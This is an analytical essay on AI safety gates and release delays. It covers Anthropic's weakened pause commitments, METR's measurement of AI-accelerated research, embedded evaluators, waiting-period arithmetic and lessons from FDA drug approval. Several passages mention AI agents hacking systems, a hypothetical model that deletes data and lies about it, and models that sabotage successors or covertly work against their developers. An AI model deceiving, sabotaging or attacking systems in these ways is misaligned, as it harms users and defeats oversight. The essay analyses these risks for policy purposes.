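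The October 2024 version extended the exception to cover the actions of rival developers. If another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, gave up the general promise. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this is that if a careful company stops while a careless one carries on, the world may get the same dangerous model from a worse developer. But the new rule frees Anthropic from its promise when the race is close, which is when every company is most tempted to cut corners. The policy's new risk reports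 and safety roadmaps help outsiders judge Anthropic's decisions but don't commit it to stopping.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause since April 2025, though it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. If every company followed that rule, the others' standards could still drift down to just above those of the least careful developer. Google DeepMind left itself more room in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that whether it adopts the protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. These clauses matter even if nobody invokes them, because each company can see that its rivals' promises are conditional.

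In June 2026 Anthropic offered to join a coordinated slowdown if its rivals verifiably did the same, according to Mentat, an AI commentary site. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The offer requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody builds a way to verify a slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to helping build one by admitting outside evaluators, whether or not other companies did so.

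Anthropic's position on binding rules has been less steady. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, although an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. Six weeks later, Amodei outlined a much stronger law, but it had no bill text or sponsor.

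### What waiting cost in 2026

Companies accepted setbacks in 2026 even though their written promises had become weaker. OpenAI paused training twice and gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it had disclosed in July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). When it later delayed pretraining its next model, it also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

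The cost of these gates is difficult to estimate. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. The warning is weak evidence of an actual loss, since companies list many possible risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The largest claimed sacrifice is Anthropic's delay of Mythos. In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible, because four months is a long time in this industry. But Amodei was describing his own decision, and nobody can observe how far ahead Anthropic would have been without the delay. The model was also in use for part of that time, since Glasswing's partners had it from April.

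Amodei calls the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's rivals did not slow their releases. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before Neon.

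Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic gave up much. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The shares rose about 7% on the morning that news of the delay broke. The blog admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

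The blog is right that Anthropic had plenty to sell in the autumn. But delaying pretraining in November would not have affected that month's products, because the model would have needed months of further work anyway. If the delay was costly, the cost will appear in 2027, when the next model arrives later than it would have and perhaps later than its competitors. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models could hurt its business sooner. Scripps News reports that Amodei described the setbacks to internal and commercial launches as "costly delays", but doesn't give a figure.

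thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. That seems a fair reading of 2026. It also means that the company's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do if a delay threatened to cost it the lead altogether.

### How METR measured Anthropic's speed

Meanwhile, Anthropic's research was speeding up. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating the company's work. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

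METR had far more access than outsiders normally get. It saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, test scores for internal models and forecasts for future ones, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. METR also interviewed employees.

Anthropic combines many test scores into a single number, the AECI, which it bases on an index from the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's best models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

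The estimate depends partly on METR's data for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Newer internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Holding back releases therefore makes a company's progress harder to see. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump with Mythos.

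METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which was mainly helping human researchers and not yet working alone. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR found this kind of evidence very hard to interpret, partly because it came from informal polls. A large gain for individuals can coexist with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

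Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are believable, and the second is a real safety concern, but Anthropic was also about to sell its shares to the public when it decided what to remove.

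The access did expose a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it believed. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public sentence was true on Anthropic's central estimate but misleading. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

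That small difference could affect a gate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. When a company estimates how close it is to a threshold it must act on, the way it rounds that estimate can postpone the gate.

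The finding supports Amodei's warning, since he had named AI's growing role in building AI as his first reason for slowing down. It reflects less well on Anthropic, which was getting faster while its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. The six-week delay is also small compared with the speedup. If Anthropic improves at twice its old rate and loses six weeks of every year completely, it still makes as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 1.8 years at the old rate (2 × 46/52). At that rate, the same delay also loses about twice as much progress as it would have a year earlier, which makes waiting harder for any company whose rivals carry on.

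METR finished its work before the 14-day rule and before the November date from which Anthropic postponed pretraining. METR would have to repeat the measurement to find out whether those steps slowed Anthropic down.

### Evaluators inside the company

The two-company example lacked verification, and embedded evaluators are the industry's main attempt to provide it. Amodei wants them to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for having them on site because many risks depend on a company's monitoring and its response to alarms, which outsiders can't assess by questioning a finished model.

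In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. If METR thinks the company has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. These terms are better than those for METR's separate report on Anthropic's speed. So far, METR is the only evaluator with these terms. SecureBio, which does narrower reviews,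 needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of AI companies' models, some of which it needs for its research. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, though losing that access could hinder METR's work.

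Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that big banks, Anthropic's own comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The six can partly make up for this by choosing what to examine without telling Anthropic in advance.

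Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. The four arrangements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they can talk to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
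| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She argues that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. That would probably discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly.

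Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the program as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly committed to it.

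OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Apollo is also allowed to explain publicly how the restrictions limited its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this permission as essential. These studies are useful, and Apollo's could find faults that OpenAI's staff have missed. But the criticism is justified, because evaluators get access only to selected people and materials for a few weeks or months, which is less than an employee has.

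thezvi makes a more important objection, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A rival deciding whether to wait needs to know exactly that. Transluce could learn that OpenAI's alignment tests are excellent without learning whether the company had started a training run it had promised to postpone.

No published term at either company lets an evaluator stop a release or a training run. METR's main power over Anthropic is that it can embarrass the company by publishing its findings, which can have some effect. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, and the second took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. But the threat of publication works only if the findings come out in time and customers, investors or officials care about them.

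METR published its report on Anthropic's speed a week after finishing eleven weeks of work, which is quick for research. But Heron's developer would need to hear within days that Tern's developer was preparing to launch. An evaluator could tell it that the other company had broken the agreement, without giving any technical details. Passing even that between competitors might raise problems under competition law, and Amodei expects some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

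## When does a delay change what happens afterwards?

A delay can make no difference even if the company keeps its promise to wait and evaluators confirm that it did. The effect of a gate is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so anyone judging whether a two-month hold on Tern did any good has to estimate what would have happened if its developer had released it on time.

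### Five ways for a delay to achieve nothing

A delay can prevent harm only if the model would otherwise have gone ahead. Suppose Tern's developer postpones pretraining from November to January for safety reasons, but its new data centre won't have electricity until January. Pretraining would then have started in January anyway. The best evidence that a decision to wait caused a delay is a date the company had set beforehand. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its cancellation clearly kept a product off the market. Google gave no date for the wider release of Gemini 4 Argon, so outsiders can't tell whether its safety work delayed the model by thirteen days or not at all.

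For a delay to matter, the harm also has to come through the route that the gate closes. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with its other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay therefore does almost nothing to slow AI research, though it does more to protect against theft of the weights.

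A substitute may become available before a delay ends. Two graduates published their copy of the largest GPT-2 for anyone to download more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

Even with no substitute, a delay changes what happens afterwards only if somebody uses the time. If Tern's release is delayed for 60 days while its testers are busy with another model, Tern will have the same faults on day 61. How much a well-used delay would achieve is hard to say. In an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a 12-month pause at the start of a period of very fast AI progress cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. But the paper sets the productivity of safety research at a value chosen to produce the 40%. When it doubles the length of the fast period from 18 to 36 months, it adjusts that value so that the pause still gives 40%.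 The economic model can be used to compare ways of slowing down, but it is not evidence that a real pause would help this much.

Finally, the gain has to outlast the delay. If the developer assigns 40 people to read Tern's suspicious conversations during early access and moves them to other work at the public launch, the protection they provide ends just as the number of users jumps. Repaired flaws stay repaired after the delay ends, which is the main advantage of the patching done while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

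### The arithmetic of a six-month hold

Suppose criminals would use Tern to cause *h* incidents a month. The developer holds Tern back for *d* months, and a comparable model with open weights appears after *s* months. The ability then stays scarce for *m* months, where *m* is the smaller of *d* and *s*. If defenders use that time to reduce the later rate to *k* incidents a month, then over *H* months from the original release date:

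incidents prevented = *hm* + (*h* − *k*)(*H* − *m*)

The first part is the number of incidents avoided while nobody outside has the ability. The second is the lasting benefit of the preparations. The table uses invented numbers. It assumes 10 incidents a month, a six-month hold and a 24-month period, which would otherwise bring 240 incidents. In cases where defenders patch their software, they finish before criminals get the ability, and the rate falls to 7 a month.

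| During the hold | Calculation | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No patching, no substitute | 10 × 6 | 60 |
| No patching, substitute after four months | 10 × 4 | 40 |
| Patching, no substitute | 10 × 6 + 3 × 18 | 114 |
| Patching, substitute after four months | 10 × 4 + 3 × 20 | 100 |

Without patching, the substitute means the last two months of the hold have no benefit, and it reduces the hold's total benefit by a third. With patching, the reduction is only about an eighth, because a patched hospital is safer against every model.

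If the developer had spent the six months improving Tern's own filters, the result would be much closer to 40, because criminals would move to the substitute, which doesn't have those filters. A developer that expects a substitute soon should therefore spend more effort repairing other people's software and less perfecting its own product's refusals.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The strongest open-weight models mostly come from China, so the gap between Chinese and American models is a rough guide to how soon a substitute will appear. The research group Epoch AI has found that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models was three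 to six months, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could now grow to nine.

A six-month hold would keep Tern's abilities scarce throughout if the lag were seven months, but half of the hold would be wasted if the lag were only three months.

These averages may not apply to the ability that worries the developer. Tom's Hardware describes recent Chinese models as disappointing, especially in cybersecurity. But ChinaTalk says Chinese developers are closest to the Americans in agentic coding, and points out that writing an attack is largely a coding task. A developer worried about hacking would learn more by running its own hacking tests on the best open-weight models than by relying on a general index.

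Epoch measures the lag using public release dates, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead. If American companies began holding every model longer before release, the measured lag would shrink even if Chinese developers got no faster.

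The lag can change quickly too. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rentals provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the computing power it can use to train its most advanced models. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule, but if it does, substitutes may arrive later.

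### When the substitute depends on the model being held

So far we have treated the substitute's arrival date as fixed, but followers learn from the models they are trying to match. They can train on a released model's answers, copy methods that others have shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

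According to ChinaTalk, leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that Chinese developers make up about six and a half months of that by training on American models' answers without authorization. This estimate is based on scarce data, and other estimates vary considerably.

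Suppose a follower can match Tern four months after its release by training on its answers, but would need ten months on its own. If the developer releases Tern immediately, the substitute arrives in month 4. If it holds Tern until month 6, the follower can't start copying it until then, and the substitute arrives in month 10. The ability stays scarce for all six months of the hold. The four-month limit therefore applies only if the follower could have built its model in four months without Tern.

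This is a good reason to expect release delays to have a larger effect than the simple arithmetic implies. However, followers can still learn from earlier models, published research and stolen secrets. American companies have made copying harder, partly by hiding their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, followers will be further behind whether or not a release is delayed, and a delay will slow them less because they would have learned less from the release.

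### Harm that only one model would cause

Substitutes limit how much a delay can reduce misuse, because a criminal who can't get Tern can use another model. Substitutes don't limit a delay in the same way when the danger is Tern's own behaviour. Suppose Tern sometimes deletes customers' data and lies about it. Its developer finds the fault in month 5 of a six-month hold and fixes it before release. An open-weight model released in month 4 might have faults of its own, but it doesn't cause Tern's deletions. The hold and the repair prevent all the damage Tern's fault would have caused, including the damage after month 6.

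The delay could still do harm if customers who were waiting for Tern switched to a more dangerous model, and that harm should count against the benefit. But the developer can't argue that fixing Tern is pointless because Tern's abilities are already available elsewhere.

The same is true of a break-in during testing or a model that sabotages its successor. When a company argues that holding back a model would achieve nothing because rivals will soon match it, the strength of that argument depends on whether the danger comes from how people might misuse the model or from what the model might do without being asked.

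### How could a 60-day wait cost 126 days?

A rival can also make up for time lost to a gate, and the developer can do the same by continuing its research with an older model. In September, Amodei suggested that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long a delay would result from Amodei's later proposal for a 60-to-90-day research wait and from Anthropic's 14-day version.

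In the AI Futures Project's latest model of "takeoff", the period in which AI speeds up its own development, a 60-day wait before using each new AI model delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The total delay is longer than one wait because the rule applies again to later AI models. It is still far shorter than a year or two because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

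Suppose Tern makes research 3 times as fast as it would be without AI, and its predecessor makes it 2.5 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, staff using the predecessor do the equivalent of 150 days of research without AI. With Tern they would have done 180. Once they can use Tern, they make up the missing 30 days of work in 10. In general, with *L* for the length of the wait and *v* for the speed of research with each model:

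time lost = *L*(1 − *v*(old) / *v*(new))

If Tern instead made research 10 times as fast, the same wait would set it back 45 days. A waiting period therefore has little effect when each model is only slightly better than the last, and a much larger effect when a new model is far better. It is meant to prevent the largest jumps in research speed, so it is more useful than it looks today.

Häggström made a simpler estimate of the delay from the 14-day rule. He assumed that six more generations of models would take Anthropic past the point where it could stop its AI, and that no progress would happen during the waits. Even with that second assumption, the total delay is only 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long, partly because they allow research to continue.

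The AI Futures Project has published its own estimates, which are close to theirs.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | No separate estimate |

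The last column comes from Gould and Bostock and the others from Lifland. His figures are the middle values of wide ranges. For the 60-to-90-day wait, he assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Both sets of results come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one. If that modelling is wrong about how much a better AI speeds up research, all of these estimates are wrong.

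### Is a longer wait the answer?

Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants them to be longer. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested letting a model help with AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. The public would then usually get a model before it began working on its successors. The rule would also postpone when a model could sabotage AI research or train the next model to share its goals. The group argues that people who don't expect AI to speed up its own development should find the rule easy to accept, since they would expect it to have little downside.

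Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, according to The Straits Times. That matters if testers use the time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer give an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a checkpoint's weights, then use that checkpoint only for safety tests for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, such as another model already causing damage, the auditor could approve early use of one named checkpoint.

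The wait might need to grow because some faults take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or after one has run for weeks. annawang would let training continue during the wait, partly because a rule that also stopped training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

Gould and Bostock's figure of 126 days doesn't measure this benefit. If testers find on day 40 that Tern falsifies data, they have kept those data out of Tern 2, and it hardly matters how many days the wait delayed superintelligence. The developer gets only the delay if testers find nothing because they didn't look.

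### What economists say about adopting technology slowly

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) says people can learn about a new technology by waiting, because information arrives over time, or by doing, because use reveals effects that nobody could have found otherwise. The paper places Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's 2024 work in the first group. They argue for adopting a powerful technology slowly while society learns how harmful it is. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in the second group, argue for limited trials before a full release.

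An invented example shows why both arguments can work. A model called Tern would bring benefits worth 5 points a month for 24 months, or 120 in total. But there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it would cause irreversible harm of 300 points. Releasing it immediately is therefore worth 120 − 0.3 × 300 = 30 points on average.

| Plan | Average result in points |
|---|---|
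| Release Tern immediately | 30 |
| Wait six months and find out whether it is dangerous | 63 |
| Wait six months and find out nothing | 0 |
| Give it to 2% of users for six months, with harm in proportion to use | 61.8 |
| Run the same trial, with harm just as great as in a full release | −26.4 |

If the developer learns whether Tern is dangerous by waiting six months, it can cancel a dangerous Tern and get 18 months of benefits from a safe one, for an expected value of 0.7 × 90 = 63 points. If it learns nothing, it has lost six months of benefits. The developer can also learn whether Tern is dangerous from the trial, with only slightly greater losses than from waiting, provided that a small trial can do only a small amount of harm. If one bad run can cause the whole disaster, the trial is worse than never releasing Tern.

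A delay gives people time to learn about a frontier AI model. Testers can study a frozen checkpoint, and outside groups can repeat each other's experiments. But what they learn about Tern may not apply to its successor, Tern 2. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* treats the transfer of safety knowledge to stronger models as one of its main uncertainties. If little of it transfers, people will know only slightly more about the next model after a long delay than they would have without one.

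Limited trials protect better against misuse than against loss of control. Fifty careful customers will probably commit much less fraud than fifty million members of the public. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, so a limit on users would not have made the attack smaller. For that kind of danger, a trial is safe only if the sandbox contains the model. Trials must also be reversible, which rules out publishing the weights.

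*Technology Speed Limits* combines both kinds of learning. It recommends capping how fast a technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. It proves that, in its model, this rule gives the best worst-case result, whatever the developer wants or is learning. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would still want to follow later. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), similarly supports small supervised trials and quotas that change with the regulator's beliefs. It found that other flexible rules could do extremely badly when the developer knew things that the regulator didn't.

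Regulators of frontier AI know less than developers, as METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private estimates showed. A cap on growth fits staged access well, since a company can go from 50 customers to 500 and then to 5,000. It fits a model's abilities less well, because one training run can produce a large jump that can't be split into smaller steps afterwards. These papers also focus on a regulator and a single developer. In practice there are several, and Heron's developer may release its model while Tern's is still waiting for evidence.

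### Postponed benefits

Delay also does harm, most obviously by making people wait for a useful model. If Tern would help researchers find treatments for a disease, a six-month hold could postpone those treatments by six months, and some patients would die in the meantime. Everyone else would still benefit, but later. Amodei lists AI's benefits among his reasons for rejecting a pause.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing models could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, as long as companies built enough data centres to run them. This opinion is plausible because many organizations have barely started using the models they can already buy. It is less convincing for scientific problems that only the newest model can solve.

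A regulator can also choose a gate that doesn't take benefits away from customers. A waiting period for research, for example, lets customers use the new model from the first day. The AI Futures Project has proposed requiring companies to use a large share of their computing power, perhaps 70%, to serve customers. This would slow research while making existing models more widely available. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of slowing development outweigh the costs. They want any intervention to keep existing AI spreading as fast as possible, and ideally to speed up its spread.

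### Defenders kept waiting

A delay can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose a hospital must wait six months for Tern, but criminals get an open-weight substitute after four. The delay protects the hospital for the first four months, but for the last two, criminals have a tool that the hospital lacks.

Staged access works for organizations on the list because it gives defenders the model first, as Anthropic and Google did. For everyone else, the developer should set its timetable by when it expects a substitute to arrive. If it expects one in month 4, it should give small hospitals access or finished patches by month 3, even if its own safety work would ideally take longer. It should also keep testing open-weight models during the hold so that it can act sooner if a substitute arrives early.

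### Work that moves to less careful developers

If Tern's developer waits, customers and researchers may move to a company with weaker safeguards. A rule that applies to all frontier developers in a country prevents much of this at home, but it doesn't bind developers abroad. In his September essay, Amodei argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, unrestrained Chinese projects will overtake them.

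According to the waiting-period estimate, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. If Chinese developers didn't slow down, that would leave the United States between two and five months ahead, depending on whether its present lead is six and a half months or nine, as ChinaTalk estimates. This calculation is rough, because the lead could change a great deal before then.

There are good reasons to think Chinese developers would slow down too. The AI Futures Project argues that they would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advanced methods to steal. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or use of AI in research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. It expects release delays to preserve or even widen the real gap, since American companies would keep improving their models while their rivals had less to copy.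 thezvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, and adds that the United States has other ways to restrain China's progress.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that no lead over China will ever seem large enough for the US to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large the lead needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. She believes they overestimate China's progress because they mistake its ambitions for achievements. Her criticism is useful even to people more worried about China than she is. A government that says it will slow down once its lead is safe should specify how many months of lead it needs, or it will always have a reason to put off slowing down.

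### Larger jumps

Holding back a model may also make the next release more abrupt. If Tern's developer skips Tern and later releases Tern 2, users go straight from Tern's predecessor to a model two generations ahead, without the chance to adjust to Tern or discover its faults first.

A delay doesn't always make the jumps in capability between public models larger. If a developer holds every model for six months and skips none, the public gets each one six months late, but the jumps stay the same size. A jump grows when a developer abandons a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or holds a model back until the next is ready. The developer can reduce the shock by publishing the held model's test results and giving a small group access to it.

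Pausing research could cause a more serious jump in AI capability later. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats capability as the combined result of spending, better hardware and better software. If software research stops while companies keep buying chips, many software improvements may still be untried when AI becomes able to automate research. There would then be enough computing power to run a huge number of AI researchers, which could find those improvements very quickly. In one run of the model, faster early growth in spending more than doubled the maximum speed of progress, and the author expects a software pause to have a similar effect.

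Some of the post's numbers are arbitrary, and the author warns that it may be wrong in important ways. The danger it describes depends on what is paused. Holding back one finished model doesn't stop software research, and a 60-day wait slows it only a little. A long pause in research carries more of this danger, unless the same rule also limits the computing power that companies can use when they resume.

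## What have approval gates done in medicine and aviation?

Medicine and aviation have had approval gates long enough for researchers to measure the results instead of relying only on economic models. The United States has checked new drugs before sale since 1938 and has changed the rules several times, so economists can compare outcomes before and after each change.

### Drug trials as a staged gate

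A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. After laboratory and animal tests, the company sends the FDA a plan for testing the drug in people. In phase 1, researchers usually give it to a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 can involve thousands of patients and normally compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA can stop the trials at any point.

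In drug trials, more people take the drug only as evidence accumulates, and staged access to an AI model works in much the same way. But staged access usually has no comparison group, so a developer that sees an attack on one of its early customers can't easily tell whether the attack would have happened anyway.

Most drugs fail before the FDA has to decide. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that about 90% of drugs that enter human trials never win approval, although the FDA approves about 60% of the applications it receives. These figures imply that of every 100 drugs that enter trials, companies give up on about 83 and the FDA refuses about 7 of the other 17. A strict final review can therefore stop drugs that companies never submit for approval, because companies have little reason to keep paying for trials of a drug they expect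 to fail.

Even a trial with thousands of patients can miss rare harms, so doctors and companies keep reporting side effects after approval. A small group of early users can likewise miss rare harms from an AI model.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Before 1962, the FDA had up to 180 days to block a drug it considered unsafe. If it did nothing, the company could start selling. In 1962, Congress removed the time limit, so a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. Congress also required proof that the drug worked, in addition to proof that it was safe.

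*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated how the 1962 amendments to US drug law affected the number of new drugs. American companies had introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of the fall was due to the amendments, Peltzman built a statistical model of the years before them, using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the amendments.

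The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Britain also tightened its safety checks in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, but it did not yet require companies to prove that drugs worked. Fear after thalidomide is therefore less likely to explain the whole American decline.

Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs were useless, which could have made having fewer new drugs a good result. Hospitals and state health programs, which had expert buyers, did not clearly favour the drugs that had passed the stricter review. He concluded that the amendments worked much like an arbitrary quota, cutting good and bad drugs alike, and that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

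Peltzman's own data can be read differently. Experts at the American Medical Association questioned the value of 16 of the 80 new drugs from 1960–62 that they assessed (20%), but only 9 of the 94 from 1964–70 (about 10%). Peltzman judged that this difference could too easily be due to chance. He also left out combinations of existing drugs, which far outnumbered drugs with new ingredients and which the association criticized especially often. If the law mainly removed useless combinations, his calculation missed much of its benefit.

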